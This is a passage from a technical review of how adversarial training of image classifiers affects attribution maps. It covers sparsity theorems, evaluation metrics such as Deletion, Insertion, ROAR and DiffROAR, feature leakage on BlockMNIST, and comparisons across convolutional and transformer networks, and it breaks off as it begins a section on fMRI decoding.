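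$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_\varepsilon(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the n clean training inputs. In the second, r_ε(x) is the furthest that a perturbation within the budget can move the output in the wrong direction (up for label 0, down for label 1). This term is a nonlocal total variation, meaning that it adds up how much the function varies over small neighbourhoods. The last term is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Like TRADES, the objective separates accuracy on clean inputs from sensitivity to perturbations.

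If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute difference |f(x) − y|, the first two terms add up to exactly the adversarial loss. For example, an input with label 0 has a clean loss of f(x). Its worst loss under attack is the largest output within the perturbation budget, which is f(x) plus the largest possible rise, the sum of the first two terms. The equality fails for cross-entropy, which nearly everyone uses, because that loss is not a linear function of the output.

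The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The ratio λ/ε has to approach a positive number α, and ε must not shrink too fast. Under these conditions, the best solutions approach a Bayes classifier, meaning a function with the lowest average loss that any function in the class can reach on the whole data distribution. (Strictly, the theorem guarantees this for a subsequence of the solutions.) If several functions tie, the limit is one that minimises

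$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here the Barron semi-norm [f]_𝓑 measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent it. For a linear classifier, the whole expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which is known to encourage sparse weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the expression uses the ℓ2 norm of the gradient instead of the ℓ1 norm.

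Training with a vanishing budget thus does not reduce accuracy in this limit; it only selects among equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. Near the edges one label is 90% likely, but in a central square with sides of length 1 both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine the boundary there. Standard training on 1,000 points produced a highly irregular boundary. Adversarial training and the related objective, both with ℓ∞ budgets, produced boundaries with long stretches parallel to the axes. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so along these stretches only one of the gradient's two entries is non-zero. With ℓ2 budgets, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

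The gradient term explains the diagonal boundary better than the axis-parallel ones. The boundary has to connect two opposite corners of the central square. If the inputs are spread evenly, the penalty for a sharp boundary is its length times the norm of a unit vector perpendicular to it. With lengths measured in units of the square's side, the ℓ2 penalty is 1.41 for the diagonal and 2 for a route along two sides, so the gradient term favors the diagonal. The ℓ1 penalty is 2 for both, so the gradient term favors neither, and the complexity term or the course of training must determine which boundary the network learns.

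The assumptions are also far from image classification in practice. The probability density of the inputs must be continuous and above zero everywhere in the domain, whereas photographs seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Training must find a solution very close to the best one. Even large datasets may also be too small for the limit to be a good approximation. Lunk and colleagues suggest n hidden units and a budget of ε = n^(−1/3) as one choice that meets their conditions. With this choice, one of the quantities that must go to zero, log^{3/2}(n)/(ε√n), is still about 5 at a million examples.

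One experiment tested the objective on a case close to the theorem, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units that distinguishes frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The average Hoyer sparsity of the gradients was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, compared with 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the related objective. The two methods therefore behave similarly even with cross-entropy. Normally distributed noise would also score about 0.21, so although these maps are sparser than those from standard training, they are not sparse in absolute terms.

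### Small budgets in deep networks

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in deeper networks than their theorem covers. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each, and used existing 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet. On both datasets, training with small budgets kept clean accuracy about the same as standard training but gave clearly sparser gradients with a lower ℓ1 norm. Larger budgets made gradients even sparser and began to lower clean accuracy. The trend was the same for the share of values below a threshold and for Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on gradient magnitude, so smaller gradients alone do not explain it.

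The theorem covers only the limit of a vanishing budget, so it does not imply that sparsity increases with the budget. The linear calculation does suggest this increase, since a larger ε also removes stronger features. It also suggests why the first gains in sparsity reduce accuracy only slightly. A small budget removes only features whose link with the label is weaker than ε, and a classifier loses little accuracy without a few of those. The loss would still be large if thousands of weak features carried most of the information, as they do in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues.

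How small the budget must be to keep the loss of clean accuracy low varies between experiments. On CIFAR-10, Chalasani and colleagues' model lost 0.57 points of clean accuracy at 1/255, while Tsipras and colleagues' model lost about 2.6 points at 2/255. Someone who wants sparser maps but doesn't need robustness to strong attacks could reasonably train at about 1/255.

To check that the ℓ∞ budget was responsible for the sparsity, Lunk and colleagues varied two other settings of the CIFAR-10 networks. More weight decay in standard training hardly affected Hoyer sparsity. Training with ℓ2 perturbations changed clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or even fell as the budget grew. The ℓ2 result is the best evidence that sparsity comes from the geometry of the attack rather than from robustness in general. It also confirms that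 the ℓ1 norm of a gradient can change without the gradient becoming sparser.

In an ImageNet network adversarially trained at 1/255, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but far more were close to zero than after standard training. The maps were also sparser for classes that were not in the picture, so a sparse map does not show that the network has found evidence for the class in question. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradients of the scores for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The gradients looked like noise in the standard network but were sparse and structured in the adversarially trained networks.

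### Choosing the structure of the map

If an ℓ∞ budget penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, other limits on the perturbation should favour other kinds of map. Gong and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a cost h(δ), which they subtract from the loss when searching for the worst perturbation. By the same linear approximation,

$$\max_\delta\,\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-h(\delta)\big] \;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y) + h^*\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big), \qquad h^*(z)=\sup_\delta\,\big[\langle\delta,z\rangle-h(\delta)\big]$$

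The function h* is the convex conjugate of h, the penalty on perturbations. To get a desired penalty h* on the attribution map, one chooses the h that produces it. An ℓ∞ budget is the special case in which h is zero for perturbations with ℓ∞ norm up to ε and infinite for larger ones.

One variant divides the image into patches and limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation within each patch. The resulting penalty is the sum of the gradient's Euclidean lengths in the patches. Gradient entries of 3 and 4 contribute 5 to this sum if they share a patch and 7 if they do not, so the penalty favours maps that concentrate on a few connected areas. Another variant leaves changes of up to ε₁ per pixel unpenalised and penalises larger ones quadratically. The resulting penalty on the gradient is ε₁ times its ℓ1 norm plus ε₂ times its squared ℓ2 norm. Statisticians call this combination the elastic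 net and use it to make feature selection more stable.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In most of their experiments they computed the perturbation in one step. They also tested whether the maps marked useful pixels. For this they removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels from all the images, retrained a classifier on each version and took the difference in accuracy, a measure known as DiffROAR. A higher value means that the top-ranked pixels carried more information about the class. Some of the results were:

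| Training | Gini index | Clean accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.465 | 89.04% | 1.81% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.46% | 2.95% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.13% | 2.12% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.85% | 1.97% |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 0.501 | 86.83% | 2.57% |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.80% | 0.40% |
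| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.574 | 87.67% | 3.24% |

The researchers rescaled the images to a standard deviation of 1, so these budgets are not on the usual 0-to-1 scale. The smallest ℓ1 budget made the maps sparser and slightly raised clean accuracy. Larger budgets made the maps sparser still, but DiffROAR fell back almost to its level for standard training, so the sparsest maps were not the best at showing which pixels matter. As expected, the patch penalty raised the Gini index least, because it does not discourage spreading the gradient within a patch.

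For the ℓ1 penalty, the one-step perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues had found that training with this method at large perturbation budgets gives no resistance to PGD. The ImageNette results don't include robust accuracy, so the networks with sparse maps may not have been robust. When Gong and colleagues used several steps instead of one, the maps became less sparse with the ℓ1 penalty and more sparse with the elastic net.

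Gong and colleagues also added the gradient penalty to standard training. This failed to produce structured maps, although it should have worked as well as adversarial training if the linear approximation were the whole explanation. They think the penalty makes the objective hard to optimise. Their comparison consists of example maps, but it suggests that the structure of the maps depends on how training proceeds as well as on the formula that adversarial training approximates.

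The penalty also has a trivial minimum, since a classifier that gives every image the same output has a gradient of zero. When the researchers shuffled the training labels and used the elastic-net variant, the network gave the same prediction for every image, and its maps were entirely zero.

A simpler way to get a sparse map is to set the small values of an ordinary gradient to zero. Gong and colleagues measured the fidelity of such maps by removing pixels in order of their scores and recording how the output changed. After 100 removal steps, the thresholded maps did 36% worse than the full gradient. Their own method shows the complete gradient of the trained network, so it avoids this loss of fidelity, but it cannot explain a classifier already in use.

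The last variant from Gong and colleagues steers the map towards places where people look. It uses the CUB-GHA dataset, which records where bird experts looked in photographs while identifying the species. Training penalizes perturbations lightly outside the areas the experts looked at and heavily inside them, which should suppress the gradient outside. With the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of the map and the top 5% of the gaze record rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An ℓ2 penalty without the gaze weights left the overlap between 31.8% and 34.2%.

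The theory requires all the weights to be positive, but the version they used reversed the perturbation on the pixels that received the most attention, so that it lowered the loss there instead of raising it. Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves marked pixels unchanged during training, while this one alters them in a way that helps the classifier. This encourages sensitivity to those pixels, and the closer match with human gaze reflects that encouragement. It does not show that the network would have relied on the same parts of the bird without it.

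## Twelve ImageNet networks under nine attribution methods

Most of the evidence that adversarial training makes attribution maps clearer comes from gradient-based maps. Nourelahi and colleagues tested whether other kinds of map also improve. They took five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and added two AdvProp networks. They applied nine attribution methods (gradient-based, activation-based and perturbation-based) to test sets of 2,000 images.

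Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 19.9 points for ResNet-50 (from 76.15% to 56.25%) and by 11.0 points for DenseNet-161 (from 77.14% to 66.12%). In DenseNet-161, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

The adversarially trained networks were also less confident, meaning that they gave lower probabilities to the classes they predicted. A likely reason is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. If a two-class network gets only 60% of the attacked training images right and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 1.85. With a probability of 0.60, the average loss is only 0.67. Training on images that remain hard to classify therefore penalizes high confidence. The resulting lower confidence distorts two common scores for attribution maps.

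### Scores based on the object's position

The pointing game counts a map as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. The score is the share of hits, so it depends on one pixel of each map and on the size of the boxes. If a box covers 60% of an image, a randomly chosen pixel has a 60% chance of being inside it.

Weakly supervised localisation, so called because the network is trained on class labels alone, uses more of the map. The tester keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws the smallest box around them and compares it with the person's box. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 normally counts as correct.

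If the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of 140 by 100 that contains it has an IoU of 0.71 and passes. A map that marks only a bird's head might produce a 40 by 40 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.16. That map fails this test but passes the pointing game, and it may correctly show what the network used.

Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks localised objects better than standard ones with gradient-based methods, but found no significant difference with activation-based or perturbation-based methods. Grad-CAM and RISE were consistently the best of the nine methods. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM would therefore have little reason to give up 20 points of ResNet-50's clean accuracy in the hope of better localisation.

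The way the methods work suggests why only one group benefits. An input gradient passes back through every layer to the individual pixels, so it shows a standard network's sensitivity to small, scattered changes. Adversarial training mainly reduces this sensitivity. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, and RISE and LIME hide whole regions at a time, so the sensitivity has little effect on their results even before adversarial training.

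### Insertion and Deletion

Deletion and Insertion require no boxes. Deletion replaces pixels with a neutral value such as grey, in order from highest to lowest attribution, and records the probability that the network gives to the original class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. If the prediction depends on the highest-scoring pixels, the probability falls early and the area is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

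Suppose that the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels disappears. With straight lines between these points, the Deletion score is

$$\frac{0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0/2}{4} \approx 0.29$$

A map that ranked the same pixels badly might give 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0, for a score of 0.61.

Deletion and Insertion scores allow a fair comparison between two maps of the same network, because both curves start at the same probability, but they can mislead when the networks differ. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores correlate strongly with a network's confidence. A less confident network has a lower curve, which improves its Deletion score and worsens its Insertion score. Deletion therefore favours adversarially trained networks, which are less confident, and Insertion favours standard ones.

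The bias appears even when nothing but confidence differs. Take a network with 1,000 classes and make a copy whose logits are all multiplied by 0.7. The copy predicts the same class for every image. The gradients of its logits are also 0.7 times the original ones, so its gradient maps rank the pixels in exactly the same order. Now suppose that the correct class's logit exceeds the other 999, which are all equal, by z. Its probability is e^z/(e^z + 999), and Deletion might proceed like this:

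| Pixels removed | Lead z in the original | Probability, original | Probability, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.957 | 0.523 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.749 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Deletion score | | 0.34 | 0.13 |

By this score, the copy's map is far better than the original's, although the two are equally good. If Insertion raises the lead from 0 to 5, 8, 9 and then 10, the original scores 0.56 and the copy 0.22, so the original's map appears better.

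Dividing each curve by its starting probability only partly removes the bias, since the Deletion scores would still differ, at 0.36 and 0.24. In this example, plotting the lead as a share of its starting value would remove the bias, because multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change that share. Tests that retrain a classifier on the altered images also avoid the bias, since they don't use the original network's probabilities.

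Nourelahi and colleagues found that no network was best in all three of clean accuracy, accuracy on unusual images and explainability. They suggest that convolutional networks become harder to interpret as they become more accurate, but twelve networks are weak evidence for such a general rule. Ten of them form five pairs in which adversarial training changed both the accuracy and the attribution maps, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy itself makes a network harder to explain.

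### The AdvProp networks

AdvProp trains on clean and adversarial images, using a separate set of normalisation layers for each, and keeps the set for clean images. Nourelahi and colleagues found that AdvProp networks were more accurate than both standard and adversarially trained ones, but their attribution maps were no better.

The radiologists in Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, gave their highest ratings to maps from networks trained with two sets. The results would be compatible if those maps came from the auxiliary set, but this is unclear from the article's main text. The tasks also differ, since one uses radiologists' ratings of disease markers and the other uses overlap with a box around an animal.

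The training attack in AdvProp can be very mild. *pytorch classification advprop*, a public implementation for ResNet-50, gives an example command with one attack step and a budget of 1, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. It reports 77.42% clean accuracy, compared with 76.67% for standard training, and the main set stayed more accurate than the auxiliary one throughout. But Lunk and colleagues found clearly sparser gradients after ordinary adversarial training at 1/255, so a weak attack may not fully explain AdvProp's unremarkable maps. The main set probably also matters, since it lets the network classify clean images much as a standard network would.

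Xie and colleagues generate their training attacks through the auxiliary batch-normalization layers. If a tester attacked a finished AdvProp network in the same way, the attacks would be crafted against a different classifier from the one under test, and the accuracy could look high only for that reason.

In their study of dual normalisation, Zhang and colleagues combined statistics from one set with scales and offsets from the other, testing on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the main set's scales and offsets, the network had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, whichever statistics it used. With the auxiliary scales and offsets, accuracy under attack was still 46.55% when the researchers recomputed the statistics on clean images. It fell to 9.16% when they copied the statistics from the main set instead, because those statistics came from activations produced by different scales and offsets. High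 robust accuracy for an AdvProp network running on its main set would therefore be a reason to suspect the attack.

### Attribution on the object and on the background

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, outlined objects by hand in 1,200 images from STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. Unlike bounding boxes, exact outlines exclude the background around the object. They chose equal numbers of images with low, intermediate and high prediction confidence. For each attribution map, they divided the mean attribution of the object's pixels by the mean attribution of the background pixels and called the result a signal-to-noise ratio. Using means keeps large objects from scoring well just because of their size. If an object fills a quarter of the image and gets half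 of the attribution, the ratio is 3.

The team trained three architectures (18-layer and 34-layer ResNets and GoogLeNet) and compared standard training with PGD training under six attribution methods. The PGD-trained networks had higher ratios for every method except Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had also not changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in their test. In the integrated gradients examples that Santos and colleagues plotted, the main change was less attribution to the background.

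Clean accuracy fell from 82.55% to 71.30% for the 18-layer ResNet, from 86.41% to 72.10% for GoogLeNet and from 85.74% to 80.29% for the 34-layer ResNet. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.13 without a unit. This would roughly equal the usual 8/255 if the researchers had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1.

In this study the advantage extended to Grad-CAM, for which Nourelahi and colleagues had found no significant difference. The two studies used different images, networks and measures, and a ratio of means can change without moving the map's highest point or its bounding box. For the PGD-trained networks, the ratio also rose significantly with the network's confidence under the input gradient, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. Santos and colleagues take this as a sign that these three methods are reliable and that the other three,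 including Grad-CAM, are not. Their conclusion assumes that a confident network relies on the object, but the maps are meant to help establish whether it does.

Santos and colleagues also compared attribution maps across networks. The pixel rankings of FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks were more similar than those of two standard networks that differed only in optimisation method. Rankings were also very similar across PGD-trained networks with different architectures. To explain this, the team extended Etmann and colleagues' result for linear classifiers and argued that two classifiers with similar robustness must have similar gradients.

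This would follow if the two classifiers were equally robust at every possible input, but equal robustness at one input or on average is not enough. For example, linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) are both a distance of 3 from their boundaries at the input (3, 4), but the first classifier's gradient is entirely on the first pixel and the second's is almost entirely on the second pixel. The maps could instead agree because robust gradients resemble the image, so all the maps share its outlines.

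The difference between training methods shrank in deeper layers. The standard networks' attribution maps disagreed at the input, but their agreement rose from layer to layer and nearly matched that of the adversarially trained networks in the last block. This suggests that adversarial training mostly changes the early layers, which would also help explain why attribution methods that use only the last convolutional layer often show little improvement.

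In a further test on CIFAR-10, Santos and colleagues penalised large weights in one layer at a time. Accuracy under FGSM was 36.44% when they penalised the first layer and 11% to 18% when they penalised a later one. FGSM is a weak attack, but the difference is consistent with the earlier results.

### Noise on the object and on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by altering the images instead of reading maps. They built RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlines of the objects and of 18 attributes such as wings and wheels. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured accuracy. With a_fg as the accuracy under noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg as the accuracy under noise on the background and ā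 as their average, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the gap is 20 points. The average is 70%, so the largest possible gap is 60 points and the RFS is 0.33. With an average of 50%, the same 20-point gap gives an RFS of 0.20. The measure therefore adjusts for differences in how well networks tolerate noise.

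Moayeri and colleagues tested about 5,000 images at seven noise levels, ten times each. They kept the trained networks fixed and fitted only a new linear classifier for the ten classes. Every network then reached at least 90% accuracy. ResNets trained adversarially with ℓ2 perturbations had the lowest RFS of all the groups, well below that of standard ResNets. The size of the training budget made little difference. These networks were also among those that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with grey.

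Yet Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects about equally well for all the networks, which agrees with what Nourelahi and colleagues found for activation-based methods. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may not fully show a network's sensitivity.

Santos and colleagues object that the RIVAL10 study gives no uncertainty estimates and seems to have tried too few settings for the adversarially trained ResNets. The first objection is fair, but each network was given 350,000 noisy images, so random variation in the noise is unlikely to explain the results. Training more copies of each network would show how much RFS varies between them.

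Both findings could be correct, because they concern changes of very different sizes. An input gradient describes tiny changes to a clean photograph, whereas the weakest noise in the RIVAL10 study had a standard deviation of 30/255. A network might respond strongly to small changes in a ship's hull and still misclassify the ship once heavy noise hides the water. Moayeri and colleagues found that networks use water and coasts to classify ships. Adversarial training might even increase this reliance, since a small perturbation can reverse fine details of the hull more easily than the broad colour of the sea.

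If the adversarially trained networks in Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison also depend more on the background, a gradient map confined to the object would get a high localisation score in the pointing game even though it omits part of the image that the prediction depends on. The two studies used different test images, so neither can show how often this happens.

### Vision transformers

All twelve networks were convolutional, and the results may not carry over to vision transformers. Moayeri and colleagues tested several transformers, but none were adversarially trained. The transformers' RFS rose as the noise became stronger, while the ResNets' stayed mostly stable, so transformers seem to rely more on the object when the image is very noisy. Santos and colleagues expect their approach to work for transformers but say it would need attribution methods designed for them.

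*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the effect of training more directly. The transformer was fine-tuned on images with common corruptions, similar to blurring or sharpening, rather than the worst perturbations within a budget, so the training was not adversarial in the usual sense. The transformer became better at classifying new images with the same corruptions, but not with other kinds. Its visual attention changed, but the sparse features extracted from its activations did not change fundamentally.

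Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared architectures instead of training methods. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, from convolutional ones to transformers that restrict attention to local windows or replace it with a cheaper linear form. To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, they arranged the patch tokens of the final block back into a grid. They also tested attention rollout, which follows information through the network by multiplying attention matrices from layer to layer:

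$$R_L = \tfrac12\,(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

Here A_L contains the attention weights between tokens in layer L, averaged over the layer's attention heads, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token forward unchanged. The classification token's row of the final matrix R gives the attribution map.

The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the highest pointing-game scores on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on those with linear attention. On transformers with global attention, their maps were also unstable under small changes to the image. Attention rollout was stable but located objects badly.

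Nishankar and colleagues then replaced the boxes with exact object masks and measured the fraction of total attribution that fell inside. A map with its peak on the object but 70% of its weight elsewhere counts as a hit in the ordinary pointing game but scores only 0.3 on this stricter version. The Grad-CAM methods had led largely because the box-based scores were saturated, or too close to their maximum to separate good maps from mediocre ones. Saturation may also partly explain Grad-CAM's strong showing in Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, though it is harder to score well on weakly supervised localisation with a single well-placed peak.

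## Tests on data where the relevant inputs are known

An attribution map can follow an object's outline and score well for localisation, yet omit the inputs the network used. Checking for this requires knowing which inputs matter. Researchers have tried removing pixels and retraining, and constructing data in which they choose which inputs are informative.

### Remove-and-retrain tests

When a tester removes the highest-scoring pixels in an attribution map from an image, the prediction may change only because the network never trained on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid this problem. The tester removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the modified training images. If the new network is much less accurate, the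 removed pixels carried information about the class, and the map counts as good.

ROAR also favours smooth attribution maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), CIFAR-10 accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were removed when they were ranked by integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation scored much better, and slightly better than the paper's proposed method. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, so they blurred the maps from their own method, which then scored about as well, even though blurring adds no information about the network. The score probably improved because a newly trained network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot guess a missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent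 bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related measure, ROAD.

### DiffROAR

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced DiffROAR, the measure Gong and colleagues later used. It ranks each image's pixels by the size of the input gradient for the predicted class, then keeps either the top k% or the bottom k% and sets the rest to zero. The score is the accuracy of a new network trained on the top pixels minus that of one trained on the bottom pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for predicting the class than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each value of k and tested both standard-trained networks and networks PGD-trained under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. ImageNet-10 in the table is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in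 ten broad classes.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive for all k below 100% | About 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | No better than random for most k | Positive for all k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

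Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets raised the score on all four datasets. Three other convolutional architectures gave similar results. At k = 20%, standard training gave scores of roughly −5 points with DenseNet-121, 2 with Inception v3 and 1 with VGG-11, compared with about 15 after ℓ∞ adversarial training at 6/255. The results also held for gradients of the loss and when the researchers filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros.

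Gong and colleagues found instead that DiffROAR on ImageNette rose at their smallest ℓ1 penalty and fell back at larger ones, so a larger budget does not guarantee a better score. They mostly trained with one-step perturbations, while Shah and colleagues used eight steps of PGD, but the two studies also used different architectures and datasets.

### What a retrained network can show

A retrained network learns from whatever information remains, whether or not the original network used it. Suppose that every image contains two identical copies of a digit side by side, and that the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left copy. If the tester removes that copy, a new network learns from the right one and loses no accuracy, so the map appears useless under ROAR. DiffROAR at k = 50% is zero because either half is enough to classify the digit. The 2018 benchmark paper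 notes that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone.

An attribution map can also get a high DiffROAR score without showing which pixels a network uses. If a person outlined the object in every photograph, the pixels inside the outlines would probably be enough to classify most of the images. The outlines would then score well for every network, including one that relied on the background.

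Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test, DiffROAR, assumes the retrained network learns the same features as the original. They support this assumption with evidence that networks of the same architecture learn similar features across training runs. This support is weaker for adversarially trained networks because adversarial training changes which features an architecture uses, while DiffROAR estimates the best accuracy the architecture can reach on the masked images, regardless of how the original network was trained.

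The positions of the remaining pixels can also reveal the class. If they trace the outline of a ship, a new network can learn to recognise the outline even if the pixel values contain no information about the class. Gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow outlines, so some of their advantage could come from pixel positions.

The scores are good evidence that these networks have larger gradients at pixels informative about the class. They don't establish that the networks base their predictions on those pixels. Omitting the retraining would test the original network directly, but Shah and colleagues found that the results then varied between architectures. Without retraining, both standard and adversarially trained fully connected networks had positive scores.

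### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which only one part of each image contains information about the class. Each image consists of two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square patch with lines through it, which is unrelated to the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions.

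After standard training, the input gradient highlighted both the digit block and the null block. After ℓ2 adversarial training, with a budget of 2 for a ResNet-18 and 4 for a fully connected network, it highlighted the digit and almost nothing in the null block. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient map for one image also marks places where other images have their digits, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients then marked only the digit. These networks were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to ignore that position. They also ruled out noise from the random starting weights as an explanation, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients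 before training and unrelated to them.

Other attribution methods had the same problem in standard networks. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and a method that covers one patch at a time all marked the null block. In adversarially trained networks, they marked only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet.

The leaked gradient is still a correct derivative. It shows that adding digit-like strokes to the null block would change the score, which is reasonable for a network that must detect digits in both positions. But it misleads anyone who reads the map as a record of what produced this particular prediction. Adversarial training brings the gradient map closer to such a record by making the network respond less to small marks in the null block.

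### The theorem for one hidden layer

A simplified version of BlockMNIST shows how this can happen. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. One block j, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal:

$$x = \big[\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\big]$$

Here u* is a fixed pattern of length 1, each g is random noise with length at most 1, and η sets the noise level. The second half of the blocks never contains a signal.

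Shah and colleagues analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work showed that if standard training of such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one whose smallest margin over all inputs is as large as possible for weights of a fixed size. They prove that, for η below 1/(10d), some max-margin classifier has an input gradient that is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. This holds for every input, wherever its signal is. The theorem doesn't rule out other max-margin classifiers with different gradients.

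Suppose each input has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five numbers equals the label and the other nine numbers are zero. On these inputs, the classifier in the proof predicts the sign of the sum of the first five numbers. Only one of them contributes to the sum, but changing any of the five would change the sum by the same amount, so the gradient is the same for all five.

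An attacker can easily defeat this classifier. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, moving each of the five numbers against the label changes the sum by 1.75, while the signal contributes only 1. A robust classifier has to ignore small values at each position. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier which, apart from a constant factor, is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

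Each unit is active only when its number is more than 1/3 away from zero. On a clean input, only the unit for the signal is active, so the gradient is nonzero only for that number. At a budget of 0.35, the weakened signal still contributes 0.95, and the four other numbers together subtract only 0.2.

The researchers state the conjecture for budgets close to 0.5, but the formula fails there when the signal has five possible positions. At a budget of 0.45, the signal contributes 0.65, while the other numbers subtract 1.4. A higher threshold would fix this, so the mechanism remains plausible. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units and a budget of 0.35, adversarial training produced gradients that marked only the signal, while standard training produced gradients spread over all five positions. Both networks had 100% accuracy on clean inputs.

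### Brain scans with known signal regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity at many small points, called voxels. Researchers train classifiers to identify from these scans which task a person was doing, hoping to learn which brain areas distinguish the tasks. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) tested attribution maps for this purpose, first on synthetic scans and then on real ones.

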